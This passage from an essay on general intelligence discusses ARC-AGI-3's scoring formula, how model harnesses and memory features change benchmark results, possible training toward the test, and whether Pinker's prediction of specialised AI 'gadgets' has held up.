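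OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, its 2026 model, solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Yet the model scored only 7.8 per cent on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that score both scandalously low for a system that could do such mathematics and scandalously high compared with other models. We couldn't infer from either result alone how well the model does at law or cooking.

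But their argument shows only that isolated failures don't refute a claim of broad competence. A system that fails at a large share of a fair sample of tasks is not broadly competent, however strange its mind is. They also say that a single scale loses more information when abilities are weakly correlated. Benchmark scores correlate strongly across current models, so an overall score is more informative than their argument suggests, at least about tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

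*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale can't fly, but humans have built machines that let them fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. The supplement attributes this to the versatility of human minds. It accepts that generality is a matter of degree and that nobody has a mature formal theory of it.

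Chilson and Schwitzgebel use some of the same places to argue the opposite, listing the deep sea and the middle of the sky among the environments that would defeat almost all our plans. Both descriptions are accurate, because a person dropped into the ocean drowns, while people with enough time to learn and build can make a submarine. The supplement therefore recommends asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows.

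It illustrates this with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited. They differ in the same way as the basketball player with the card and the one who calculates. The example shows that "more general" can have a clear meaning without a single scale, because we don't have to decide how much each destination matters to say that Beth can reach more of them. The example doesn't show that one person could build a submarine, which took many people and a long history of engineering. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept all of this, because their definition allows a system time to learn.

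### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns by placing it in small interactive games without stating the rules or the goal. The system has to experiment to find out what each action does, what counts as success, and how to achieve it. At the launch in March 2026, people with no instructions had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

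The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needs:

score for a level = (human actions / system's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level was capped at 100 per cent. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), instead describes an "upper-median" human baseline and a cap of 115 per cent per level.

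Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in a 2025 preview of the benchmark was a small purpose-built learning program, which scored 12.58 per cent. The program described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also beat leading language models. It kept a map of the situations it had visited and worked through the untried actions. Such programs can solve a game, but they may waste many moves on actions that a person would rule out.

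The formula makes a total score hard to interpret. If all levels counted equally, a system could score about 63 per cent either by finishing every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline or by matching the baseline on 63 per cent of the levels and failing the rest. The score also doesn't measure how much a system computes between moves or how many similar games it practised beforehand, though under Chollet's own definition of intelligence that practice would count against the system.

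### The model and its harness

Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* explains that a language model needs a harness to play a game, which is the software that writes its prompts, passes on its actions, gives it tools and manages its memory. The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses.

| Model | ARC Prize's harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
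|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the first case, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material when it ran out of room. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

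ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the Standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep, and that the run cost about $26,000. Astra scored higher with a "Provider Adapter" that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The Standard run used the maximum reasoning setting, so a lack of reasoning effort doesn't explain its lower score. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

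Her headline goes too far. The memory feature knows nothing about the games, so the model must have worked out their rules. But the model couldn't have used what it worked out as well without the memory. We can't credit 62.7 points to Astra and 37.2 to the adapter, because neither would score anything alone. A basketball player who couldn't remember the last five minutes would also play much worse, and if a notebook fixed the problem, we wouldn't credit the notebook with the improvement. The model and harness achieved the 99.9 per cent together, so anyone claiming general learning ability has to specify which combination of model and harness the claim covers.

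A harness can also contain the solution. In an earlier test with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Much of the relevant ability was evidently the engineers', as with the program that solves an IQ test. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided developers report the settings and the cost.

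A model that uses no special harness may still have been trained for the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026. ARC Prize attributed its lead to better reasoning, but Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules before its first move in games with common mechanics, but did worse than the previous Opus in games that combined rules in less familiar ways. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

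The newest results are higher still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter in the results published on 4 December. The winner of the separate competition for open-source systems scored 72.56 per cent. These scores show that AI systems can now learn this kind of game very efficiently. ARC Prize says that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because the games are closed and always respond to an action in the same way. Games with a toddler have no fixed set of actions, and the toddler may respond differently to the same action. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats the ARC benchmarks as diagnostic tools, not definitions of reasoning.

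### Better and better gadgets

In the essay Aaronson hosted, Pinker predicted separate gadgets for separate jobs. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. He thought this was because the program only extrapolated text and could not represent what its user intended.

Pinker was describing 2022, and developers have since overcome much of that limitation with models that still work mainly by producing text. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes tests of one general-purpose model on spreadsheets, legal assignments, science and programming. In the legal test, the model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and use them in finished work, and a single invented citation reduces its score on the main measure to zero. OpenAI says that Astra passed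 more than twice as often as a leading rival. The figures are the company's own and mostly compare models with one another, so they don't show that Astra outperforms lawyers. But contrary to what Pinker expected, a firm that uses the same model for contracts and spreadsheets has a reason to care whether a system that is good at one job is also good at another.

His prediction has been more accurate outside office work. None of those tests involves driving a car, emptying a dishwasher or looking after a child. The protein program AlphaFold is the kind of gadget he had in mind. In the early rounds of ARC-AGI-3, a small specialist learning program also beat every leading language model, although general-purpose models overtook its score within about a year.

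Some systems don't fit either side of Pinker's contrast. AlphaGo specialised in the board game Go, but a variant of its algorithm later broke records in chess and played Atari games. The learning method was more general than any of the systems it produced. Developers now also turn general models into specialised systems. OpenAI's Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers, scored higher on the legal test than the ordinary version. Pinker could call it a better gadget, but OpenAI started with a model that could already write code and analyse spreadsheets.
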